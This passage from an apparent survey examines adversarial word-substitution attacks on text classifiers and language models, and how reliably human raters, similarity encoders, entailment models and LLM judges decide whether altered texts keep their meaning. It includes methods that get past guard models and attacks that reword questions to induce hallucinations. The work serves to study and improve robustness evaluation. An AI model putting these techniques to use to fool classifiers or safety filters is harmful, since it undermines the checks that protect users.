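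| TextFooler, BERTScore | 64.2 / 18.6 | 65.8 / 37.5 | 92.7 / 38.9 | 89.8 / 7.2 |
| TextFooler, SPE | 68.3 / 30.7 | 65.6 / 45.9 | 89.0 / 61.4 | 87.4 / 36.7 |
| TFAdjusted, USE | 1.0 / – | 2.6 / 2.4 | 0.3 / – | 0.3 / – |
| TFAdjusted, BERTScore | 5.4 / 5.4 | 5.7 / 5.7 | 5.7 / 5.1 | 2.3 / 1.5 |
| TFAdjusted, SPE | 11.7 / 9.1 | 10.8 / 9.8 | 12.6 / 11.8 | 8.2 / 4.5 |

Herel and colleagues conclude that up to 70% of adversarial examples should be discarded, though that figure is closer to the average rejection rate than to the maximum. For TextFooler with USE, raters rejected 57% of the examples from film reviews, 61% and 73% from the two sets of tweets, and 92% from Yelp. The Yelp reviews are much longer than the other texts, so the attack changes more words in each one and has more chances to damage the meaning.

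The cut-off was also lenient. If three raters give a pair a 3 and two give it a 2, the pair passes with an average of 2.6, even though two raters disagreed that the meanings were similar. Morris and colleagues required an average of "agree", which would be 3 on this scale.

### An encoder made of classifiers

Herel and colleagues attribute the filters' failures to encoders that learned largely from context, which is the usual explanation for why antonyms get similar embeddings. SPE instead uses classifiers trained on labelled data. A classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative has to separate "good" from "bad", so its internal vectors for the two words should differ.

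SPE runs a sentence through seven classifiers built with fastText, a text-classification tool, and averages the vectors they compute into one embedding. The filter accepts an altered text if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the original's is above 0.95.

With TextFooler, the recounted success rate was 1.2 to 5.1 times as high with SPE as with USE or BERTScore. The claimed rates were similar, so the gain came mainly from better examples. The 5.1 comes from Yelp, and on the other three datasets the ratio was between 1.2 and 1.7. The smallest gain was over BERTScore on hate speech, where raters accepted 70 out of 100 examples with SPE and 57 with BERTScore, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters rejected 58% of the Yelp examples made with SPE, although Herel and colleagues call the drop from claimed to recounted success with SPE "minimal".

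The TFAdjusted results are harder to interpret. With USE, the attack succeeded on only 0.3% of film reviews, whereas Morris and colleagues reported about 10% for TFAdjusted against BERT. They chose their threshold of 0.98 using a different encoder, and it may be much stricter with USE. If so, part of SPE's lead here comes from a looser threshold.

### Whether SPE checks meaning or sentiment

A classifier only has to preserve the distinctions that its task requires. When Herel and colleagues added a classifier that separates formal English from slang, the encoder got worse, because "good" and "bad" are equally formal. A sentiment classifier likewise doesn't have to distinguish a rude waiter from a rude dentist.

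Two of the seven classifiers were trained to detect sentiment, one on Yelp reviews and one on SST-2, whose sentences come from the same Rotten Tomatoes collection as the film reviews in the test. The other five were trained on emotion recognition, entailment (two classifiers), grammatical acceptability and sorting questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. On Yelp and the film reviews, the filter therefore includes a classifier trained for the same task as the one under attack. The filter can reject a text because the sentiment has changed, even if it detects little else about the meaning.

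One of the published examples shows this happening:

| Change to "This movie is so good" | USE similarity | SPE similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "good" to "bad" | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| "good" to "tasty" | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Herel and colleagues present "tasty" as a change that keeps the meaning. It keeps the approval, but few people would call a film tasty.

The results by dataset only partly support this explanation. SPE's gain was largest on Yelp, as one would expect if the sentiment classifiers accounted for most of it. But the gain on film reviews was only 1.5 to 1.6, about the same as on detecting offensive tweets, a task that none of the seven classifiers was trained for. The raters also judged meaning rather than sentiment, and they accepted more of SPE's examples on all four datasets. Rerunning the Yelp attack without the two sentiment classifiers would show how much they contribute, but Herel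 and colleagues do not report such a test.

The choice of classifiers may also have favoured sentiment. Herel and colleagues trained more than 40 and chose the seven that worked best together on 400 pairs rated for Morris and colleagues. The TextFooler ratings that Morris and colleagues published were all for text from reviews.

SPE has two further weaknesses. A fastText classifier normally averages the vectors of a text's words, so SPE cannot detect when two people's names have swapped places. And because the seven classifiers were trained separately, numbers in the same position of their vectors are unrelated. Averaging the vectors can therefore cancel out a difference that appears in one of them. Joining them end to end would avoid this.

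### Rating one replacement at a time

Hauser and colleagues asked people about individual word replacements instead of whole texts. They ran four attacks on BERT, using AG-News stories and Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words. For each attack, Mechanical Turk workers rated 100 replacements shown as bare word pairs and another 100 shown inside an eleven-word excerpt. Ten workers rated each pair from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) on whether the change preserved the meaning.

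| Attack | Average, words alone | Average, in context | Above 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

A score of 5 means "somewhat agree", so people rejected most replacements from every attack. PWWS's ratings fell the most when workers saw the context, probably because WordNet often supplies a synonym for the wrong sense, as Chiang and Lee later found. BAE had the lowest ratings even though it required a USE similarity of at least 0.936, the strictest sentence filter of the four. Only TextFooler also compared the vectors of the original word and its replacement.

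Hauser and colleagues treated an attack as valid only if every replacement in the text scored at least 5, and estimated how many attacks met this standard. If each replacement is valid with probability p, independently of the others, an attack with i replacements is valid with probability pⁱ. For TextFooler p is 0.24, which gives 24% for one replacement, 6% for two and 1.4% for three. Weighting these probabilities by how often TextFooler changes each number of words gives about 4% valid attacks. The same calculation gives about 1% for BAE. Hauser and colleagues conclude that between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

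They acknowledge that replacements are not independent, but argue that the estimate is still generous, partly because people are less likely to accept a text with several changes even if each change is acceptable. But if replacements are valid more often in some texts than in others, the estimate could be too low. For example, if replacements were valid 48% of the time in half of the texts and never in the other half, the average would still be 24%, but 5.5% of attacks with three replacements would be valid instead of 1.4%. The true share could therefore be several times higher than 4%, though still small. Herel and colleagues had people rate whole texts on longer Yelp reviews, and 8% of TextFooler's examples passed.

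Hauser and colleagues also measured how much TextFooler gains because its USE filter compares each new version of a text with the previous version instead of the original. When they kept the same threshold but always compared with the original, attack success fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG-News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. Removing the filter raised success on AG-News only from 85.0% to 88.8%.

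### Keeping the label but losing the meaning

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a much larger survey, with 378 participants and more than 3,000 original and altered reviews of up to 50 words. It covered nine attacks on sentiment classifiers. They define an altered text as valid if people still give it the original label, whatever else has changed. In a separate question, participants saw both versions and rated whether the meaning was preserved as 1 ("no"), 2 ("somehow"), 3 ("almost") or 4 ("yes").

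| Attack | Given the original label | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| FGA (a faster GeneticAttack) | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| All attacks | 71.9% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | not applicable |

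People recovered the original label for the first four attacks about as often as they did for unaltered texts. Yet no attack averaged 3 or higher for preserving meaning. Kuleshov, a 2018 attack, kept the sentiment almost perfectly but scored no higher than PWWS for preserving meaning.

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class. But people also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks did not cause all of these disagreements. If people read a reversed review as reliably as an ordinary one, the figures imply that about 22% of the alterations reversed the sentiment. If the alterations made the sentiment so unclear that readers had to guess, the figures imply that about 44% had this effect.

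The survey also covered naturalness. Participants suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the attacked texts and 21.4% of the originals, and they picked out 45.3% of the changed words in the texts they suspected. An attack could therefore get past a spam filter without fooling the person who reads the message. English proficiency affected some of the answers about naturalness but not the labels.

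Far fewer examples pass under a stricter rule for labels. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, used 14 methods to build a test set covering sentiment, paraphrase and entailment. They kept an example only if at least four of five annotators agreed on the original label, and only about 10% of the generated examples passed. The rule explains part of the gap between this 10% and the 72% in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. If each annotator independently chose the original label 72% of the time, at least four of the five would agree on it in 57% of cases.

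The way Wang and colleagues selected examples may explain more of it. Before the human check, they kept only examples that fooled two other models as well as the one under attack. A text whose correct label has changed should change all three models' answers, so this step favours invalid examples.

### Automatic scores against human answers

These ratings can also show which automatic measures agree with people. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) tuned each attack to reduce a sentiment classifier's accuracy by about the same amount, so that no attack could look better just by attempting less. Crowd workers judged 50 examples from each of three attacks on short Yelp reviews. The table shows the results when each attack had cut accuracy from 96.8% to about 75%. Scores are multiplied by 100, and TYC is a 2019 attack that uses the classifier's gradients to choose replacement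 words.

| Attack | BLEU | USE similarity | Bad paraphrase | Same sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 88.5 | 84.1 | 19% | 69% |
| HotFlip | 80.0 | 38.1 | 81% | 57% |
| TYC | 41.2 | −7.6 | 91% | 33% |

HotFlip's BLEU score is close to TextFooler's, but the workers' judgments put it close to TYC. When HotFlip replaced only a single word, BLEU was 92.6, but workers still called 69% of the examples bad paraphrases. Xu and colleagues conclude that USE similarity generally agrees with human judgments of meaning and that BLEU is less reliable. They also describe the attacks as "cheating", because many examples fool the classifier by reversing the sentiment.

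This is evidence that USE can rank attacks by their average quality, but a filter has to judge individual texts, and Chiang and Lee found USE unreliable for that. The comparison also includes only three attacks, one of which uses USE to choose its examples.

Workers in Xu and colleagues' study called 74% of TextFooler's examples good paraphrases, while Herel and colleagues' raters accepted only 8% of its Yelp examples. The studies differed in their questions, their raters and the difficulty of the task. Xu and colleagues used reviews of up to 50 words and let the attack change at most seven words, and it succeeded on about a quarter of the reviews. Herel and colleagues used much longer reviews and counted the attack as successful on nine in ten. An attack that only has to succeed on the easiest texts can use better replacements, so a validity rate measured at one success rate may not hold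 at another.

Hauser and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept replacements with higher USE similarity and with higher word similarity. But they pooled the four attacks, so part of this pattern may reflect differences between attacks. Their data also support an objection to the thresholds of 0.90 and 0.98 that Morris and colleagues chose, because those thresholds would reject some replacements that people accepted.

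### How far the ratings can be trusted

Raters often disagree about whether an altered text keeps its meaning. The *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset* comes from a contest in attacking systems that assess credibility. Its annotators judged 680 altered texts, and by majority vote 318 preserved the meaning, 246 changed it and 116 made no sense. Cohen's kappa was 0.52, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

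Raters can agree less often when the scale is finer. In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) collected ratings of how close TextFooler's texts seemed to the originals, from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different), with the changed words highlighted. The average was 2.82 for 1,800 Trustpilot customer reviews and 2.94 for 603 film reviews. Among the pairs that had three raters, all three gave the same score for only 7% of the Trustpilot pairs and 14% of the film pairs.

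On both datasets, the highest and lowest of the three scores differed by about 1.8 points on average. Three scores drawn at random from the published distributions would differ by about 2.3 points for films and 1.7 for Trustpilot. The Trustpilot ratings therefore show no clear agreement about which texts were closer to their originals.

Such noise can make an improved attack look better than it is. Tonni and colleagues took the 449 Trustpilot pairs with the worst scores, 4 or 5, and attacked the original texts again with added rules, such as leaving names unchanged. The new versions of 247 pairs (55%) got better ratings. But a pair chosen for its bad score tends to get a better one when rated again, even if the attack is no better. If the scores were pure noise, about 79% would have improved. Rating the old and new versions together would have avoided this problem.

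The same ratings can give different results depending on the cut-off. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, an earlier study by Tonni, Faustini and Dras, used a scale from 1 (certainly human) to 5 (certainly altered) to rate whether texts look computer-altered. If only scores of 4 and 5 count as suspicious, 27% of the attacked texts are suspicious, but if every score above 1 counts, 71% are. For unaltered texts, the same cut-offs give 17% and 61%. The gap between attacked and unaltered texts is 10 points either way, so it is more informative than either percentage for the attacked texts alone.

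Raters may also misunderstand the question. In a trial by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning. They had apparently judged whether both words fitted the same context. Hauser and colleagues added an explanation with an example, and used pairs such as "sofa" and "couch" to check the workers' answers.

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), 349 people read a three-sentence summary of a personal story and rated how realistically a statement followed from it, instead of judging meaning directly. An altered statement counts as preserving the meaning if it follows as well as the original, a baseline that the other surveys of meaning lack. Alterations written by language models did not rate lower than the originals, but those written by people did, so the researchers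 discarded the 70 human alterations with the lowest ratings. However, a short summary leaves out most of the story's details, and an alteration could change any of these without lowering its rating.

Even raters who make no mistakes need to know which changes in meaning matter for the task. If an attack changes "the pizza was great" to "the pasta was great" and a sentiment classifier switches to negative, the classifier has made a real error. A recount based on the whole meaning, such as the one by Herel and colleagues, would discard that example and make the classifier look more robust than it is. For sentiment, it is better to ask people to label the altered text, as in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues and the human evaluation of *LBA*. For an attack on a translation system, raters need to judge the whole meaning, because the translation has to reflect the change from pizza to pasta.

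## Entailment models and language models as judges of meaning

Two texts mean the same thing if each follows from the other. Some recent studies use this definition, called two-way entailment, instead of a similarity score. It gives the right answer in cases where word overlap and cosine similarity often fail. For example, "the dog bit the man" and "the man was bitten by the dog" each follow from the other, but "the man bit the dog" follows from neither. However, it is difficult to find a model that can apply the definition reliably.

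### Why entailment has to hold both ways

Suppose a review says "The acting is superb but the film is dull", and an attack shortens it to "The acting is superb". The original entails the short version, but the reverse is not true because the short version omits the complaint about the film. A sentiment classifier that switches from negative to positive is therefore right, but a check that tests only whether the original entails the altered text would accept the alteration and count the switch as an error.

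A paraphrase in *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) has the same fault. Pinneri and Louizos tested guard models, which score how safe a chatbot's response is. When "Don't let anyone in" was paraphrased as "Prevent any unauthorized access", the safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The original entails the paraphrase, but the paraphrase still allows authorized people in, so some of the change in score may be justified.

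An entailment model processes both texts together and outputs the probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neither. This is an advantage over InferSent, which embeds each text separately, but an entailment model can still learn shortcuts from its training data, such as treating shared words as a sign of entailment.

### An entailment check on clinical questions

Alkaeed and colleagues asked whether medical language models change their answers when a question is reworded. They argue that embeddings are a poor check of whether a rewording preserves meaning, because "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can get a high similarity score.

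They had GPT-4o-mini write ten versions of each of 200 multiple-choice questions, for example by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. Three entailment models then compared each version with the original. A version passed if at least two of the models gave entailment a probability of at least 0.85 in both directions. They also limited the probability of contradiction, but an entailment probability of at least 0.85 already keeps it to at most 0.15.

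Of the 2,000 versions, 1,776 passed. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and MedLLaMA3, then reviewed these with instructions to reject any change in diagnosis, medication, symptoms, test results or context, including severity, timing and negation. They rejected 23. A clinician reviewed the same 1,776 versions, rejected 15 and reinstated eight of the 23. That left 15 of the models' rejections in place, which implies that the models had caught every version the clinician rejected.

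About 99% of the versions that passed the entailment check were faithful, which is a good result for the final dataset but weak evidence that the check works. GPT-4o-mini had instructions to preserve every clinical fact and to leave a question alone if it could not reword it safely. If nearly all 2,000 versions were already faithful, a check that accepted everything would have done about as well. Alkaeed and colleagues also do not report a human review of the 224 versions that failed, so it is unknown how many of those were faithful.

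The check still needed a threshold. Alkaeed and colleagues tried values from 0.70 to 0.90 and chose 0.85 because the number of versions that the two language models accepted levelled off there. The same two models later reviewed the versions that passed.

### A language model as the judge

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* uses a general-purpose language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to judge entailment. The attacks reword a question so that a model's answer no longer matches the document supplied with the question. Gemini compares the original and reworded questions and returns "true" or "false" with a short reason.

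Under its instructions, equivalent questions entail each other and have the same correct answer. The new question must not omit key information, add irrelevant information or assume extra knowledge, and its technical terms must stay equivalent. For example, a question about percentage shares is not equivalent to one about ratios. Requiring the same correct answer is useful because a question makes no claim, so it is not obvious what it means for one question to entail another.

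Running this judge on every candidate would take too much compute for attacks that try thousands of them, so these attacks use a cosine threshold during the search and the judge checks only the final text. The table shows one such attack's success rate against two small models before and after the judge's check.

| Minimum cosine | Gemma 3 1B, before | Gemma 3 1B, after | Llama 3.2 1B, before | Llama 3.2 1B, after |
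|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 100% | 6.7% | 100% | 15.4% |
| 0.90 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 7.7% |
| 0.95 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 92.3% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 83.3% | 16.7% |

Even at a cosine threshold of 0.99, the judge rejected 75% of the apparent successes against Gemma and 80% of those against Llama. The paper reports lower rejection rates, 60% and 67%, because it divides by all attempts instead of by the apparent successes. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 12 to 15 questions, so a 20% success rate probably means three successes. Samples this small cannot show that 0.99 is the best threshold, but the judge rejected most of the apparent successes at every threshold tested.

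The judge also accepts some bad alterations. In one published attack counted as a success, a question about "the total number of shares of common stock" became one about "the total number per share of common stock". The model replied that it could not answer from the passages, which is reasonable because the altered question no longer makes sense. In another, a request for the best description of a disease in Tasmanian devils became a question about how to classify "an organism that spreads through physical contact". The attack that produced this second example rewards candidates that an equivalence judge accepts, so it favours any text that the judge wrongly accepts, just as a search with a cosine filter favours text that the filter wrongly accepts.

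Two people checked the judge on a sample of 150 examples. Of the pairs it accepted, one annotator rejected 19% and the other 11%. Cohen's kappa was 0.68 and 0.64 between the judge and each annotator, and 0.63 between the two annotators. On this sample, the judge agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

A judge's mistakes can make up a larger share of an attack's recorded successes than of all the rewrites the judge accepts, because a rewrite that changes the meaning is more likely to change the target model's answer.

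### Edit distance beside the verdict

The tool *perturber* (Tran, 2026) applies 68 kinds of alteration to a text, from typos to full paraphrases, so that researchers can test how language models cope with them. Tran reports edit distance, scaled for length, next to the judge's verdict on whether the meaning stayed the same, because a verdict of "same meaning" is uninformative when the text has barely changed. A judge that always answers "same" will be right whenever an alteration only doubles a space.

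Llama-3.3-70B judged 313 pairs three times each. The repeats probably added little, because Tran ran the model at temperature zero, where its answers rarely vary. On average, it answered "same" for 67% of alterations meant to preserve meaning and 15% of control alterations that changed the content.

Changes to layout, to conventions such as quotation marks, and to the spaces or quotation marks around a text all scored 100%. Most of these don't change the words, so they are the least demanding test. Rewrites by a language model are more informative. Their median edit distance reached 0.52, and Tran reports that the judge still classified them as the same question.

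Character changes, such as dropped vowels or digits in place of letters, scored low. Tran takes this as a sign that the judge distinguishes good alterations from bad ones. But Tran also says that a reader recovers the same meaning from such text, and in that case the low scores are false rejections.

Tran considered cosine similarity as the companion measure but found that it had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the judge's verdicts, so it would partly repeat them. For edit distance, the correlation was −0.37. Tran calls this nearly independent, which is an overstatement, since heavily edited texts tended to get fewer "same" verdicts. Even so, the pairing uses overlap measures for a suitable purpose, measuring how much of the wording changed, while leaving the judge to decide whether the meaning changed.

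The results are preliminary, because the 313 pairs came from only six source texts and Tran did not compare the verdicts with human ones. At least one verdict looks doubtful. The judge returned "same" when "What is the capital of France" became a question beginning "Why did the capital of France". The paper prints only the opening of the new question, but it is hard to see how the rest could make it a request for the city's name.

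### Correct answers that share no words

A judge can recognize that two model outputs are equivalent even when they share no words. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) gives the example of a passage that says Silesia became part of "the early Polish state". If the expected answer to a question about who ruled Silesia is "The early Polish state" and a model answers "Poland", the word-overlap score is 0%. An attack that changed one answer into the other would be a complete success under the Seq2Sick standard.

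Saparina and Lapata describe the two answers as identical in meaning. Strictly, "Poland" is less specific, because the early Polish state is Poland in one period. But both answers name the right state in reply to this question, and a judge needs to see the question to recognize that.

Their results show how much this can affect comparisons between systems. They scored answers to ambiguous questions by word-overlap F1 and had a language model, Qwen3 4B, count how many of the expected answers each system covered.

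| System | Word overlap | Expected answers covered, by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted reasoning model | 18.2% | 46.2% |
| Model fine-tuned on example answers | 40.1% | 48.1% |
| Model trained with word overlap as its reward | 72.9% | 78.1% |

The fine-tuned model scored more than twice as high as the reasoning model on word overlap, but their scores from the judge were almost equal. This is probably because fine-tuning trained the model to word its answers like the expected ones. Word overlap and the judge's score measure slightly different things, so small gaps between them are not very informative.

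The evidence for this judge is indirect. Saparina and Lapata compared it with a larger model from the same family and found an average difference of 1.4% in judgment accuracy, but related models can make the same mistakes. They also cite 98% agreement with people, but that figure comes from an earlier study whose prompt they adapted.

### Validation on ordinary sentence pairs

Pinneri and Louizos had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, write paraphrases and then decide which ones to keep. To validate its decisions, they compared its judgments with human ratings on 1,379 sentence pairs from the STS Benchmark.

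Their main text reports that the judge achieved over 90% precision on high-similarity pairs, but the appendix gives 64% for the standard they adopted, a human similarity rating of at least 4 out of 5. The judge accepted 301 pairs, but 108 of them were rated below 4, and it missed 145 of the 338 pairs that met the standard. Precision exceeds 90% if the required rating is lowered to 3, or if only the judge's most confident answers count. At one such confidence level, precision was 92%, but the judge found only 22 of the 338 pairs that met the standard. About half of the 108 wrongly accepted pairs were near misses, rated between 3.5 and 4.

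Precision also depends on the share of candidates that are good, so the judge's precision on the benchmark may not hold in an attack. On the benchmark, the judge accepted 57% of the good pairs and 10% of the others. The table shows how precision would change if those two rates stayed the same and only the share of good candidates varied.

| Share of candidates that keep the meaning | Share of accepted texts that keep the meaning |
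|---|---|
| 90% | 98% |
| 25% (the benchmark) | 64% |
| 10% | 38% |

A careful paraphrasing model might produce the first mix, and an attack that tries many word replacements might produce the last. The rates would probably change too, because benchmark pairs differ in many ways at once, while an attack may change only one word.

If a judge gives a score instead of a yes or no, researchers must again choose a threshold. *From Insight to Exploit* has a language model rate similarity from 1 to 10. Llama-3-70B gave only scores of 1, 2, or at least 6, so the researchers set its threshold at 6. Any threshold from 3 to 6 would accept the same texts. For GPT-4o they chose 7, because better examples appeared at that level.

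The scores were less reliable. The researchers found that Llama gave high scores to many altered texts that were much shorter than the originals and kept only fragments of them. The original may entail such a fragment without the fragment entailing the original, and a single similarity score does not distinguish between the two directions. They also found high scores for altered news claims that contained invented scenarios.

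### Small changes of meaning

The most direct way to test a judge is to plant changes of meaning and count how many it misses. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested a pair of language models this way, counting an edited text as accepted only if both models approved it. The pair accepted at most 10% of texts with a changed occupation or garbled wording, but 52% to 88% of texts with changes to minor facts. Not all of these acceptances were mistakes, because the rule allows minor changes by design and some of the planted ones were trivial. But an attack on a translator could exploit a judge that accepts changes to minor facts.

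Using two judges helped catch edits that changed the strength of an opinion. One judge, gpt-oss-120b, accepted 58% to 68% of these edits by itself, but at most 18% passed both. However, the pair also rejected many good edits. On a dataset with human labels, it rejected 84% of the failed edits and half of the correct ones, partly for faults in fluency or other changes of meaning that the human labels did not cover. The verdicts were also somewhat unstable. When the judges were given accepted edits again in a different order, they accepted only 86% to 94% of them.

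A language-model judge can agree with people on most texts and still fail to detect those whose meaning has changed. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports 94% agreement between human annotators and a GPT-4o judge on whether altered texts kept their meaning, but the judge flagged only five of 2,400 texts as failures. If both figures describe the same texts, nearly all the disagreements were cases that people rejected and the judge accepted, and a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with people almost as often. When paraphrases were rated on a five-point scale, the rank correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the average human ratings was only 0.447.

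*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) measured this problem in a related task. Language models looked for faulty items in BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. About 5.5% of the pairs were faulty, so a checker that flagged nothing would be right about 94.5% of the time. The language models found 9% to 20% of the faulty pairs, while one person found 47%. These pairs test grammar, so the figures do not apply directly to judgments of meaning.

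Checking only the texts that a judge has accepted can show how many of them preserve meaning, but not how many good texts the judge rejected. For *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025), people reviewed altered questions that a language model had accepted, 50 from each of three datasets, and found that 98%, 94% and 88% preserved the meaning. With only 50 questions per dataset, the true value behind the 88% could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 94%.

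Other judges are too strict. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) compared a panel of language models with human labels on 500 translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. The panel caught 97.4% of the translations that contained errors, but only 64.5% of the translations it flagged actually contained errors. It matched the human label for 93.4% of major errors but only 69.7% of minor ones.

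The table compares the error rates of four judges. Some figures are calculated from other published results. The two values in the second row come from the two annotators.

| Source | Texts judged | Bad texts accepted | Good texts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinneri and Louizos | ordinary sentence pairs | 10% | 43% |
| *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* | questions altered by attacks | 20% and 15% | 12% and 19% |
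| *Decodability Is Not Validity* | edited texts with human labels | 16% | 50% |
| *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* | translations from Pali | 3% | 33% |

The rows cannot be used to rank the judges, because each study used different texts and defined a bad text differently. Only the second row uses texts from adversarial attacks. It has the highest rate of false acceptance, but both of its figures are uncertain because the annotators disagreed with each other.

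Language models and human judges disagree more often when the distinctions are finer. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), a language model grouped the five answers in each set by meaning and scored how well they agreed. Its score matched the one two experts had settled on in 66 of 100 sets and was within one point of it in 91. Such a judge could help compare the average consistency of two systems, but an attack's success rate depends on a yes-or-no decision about each text.
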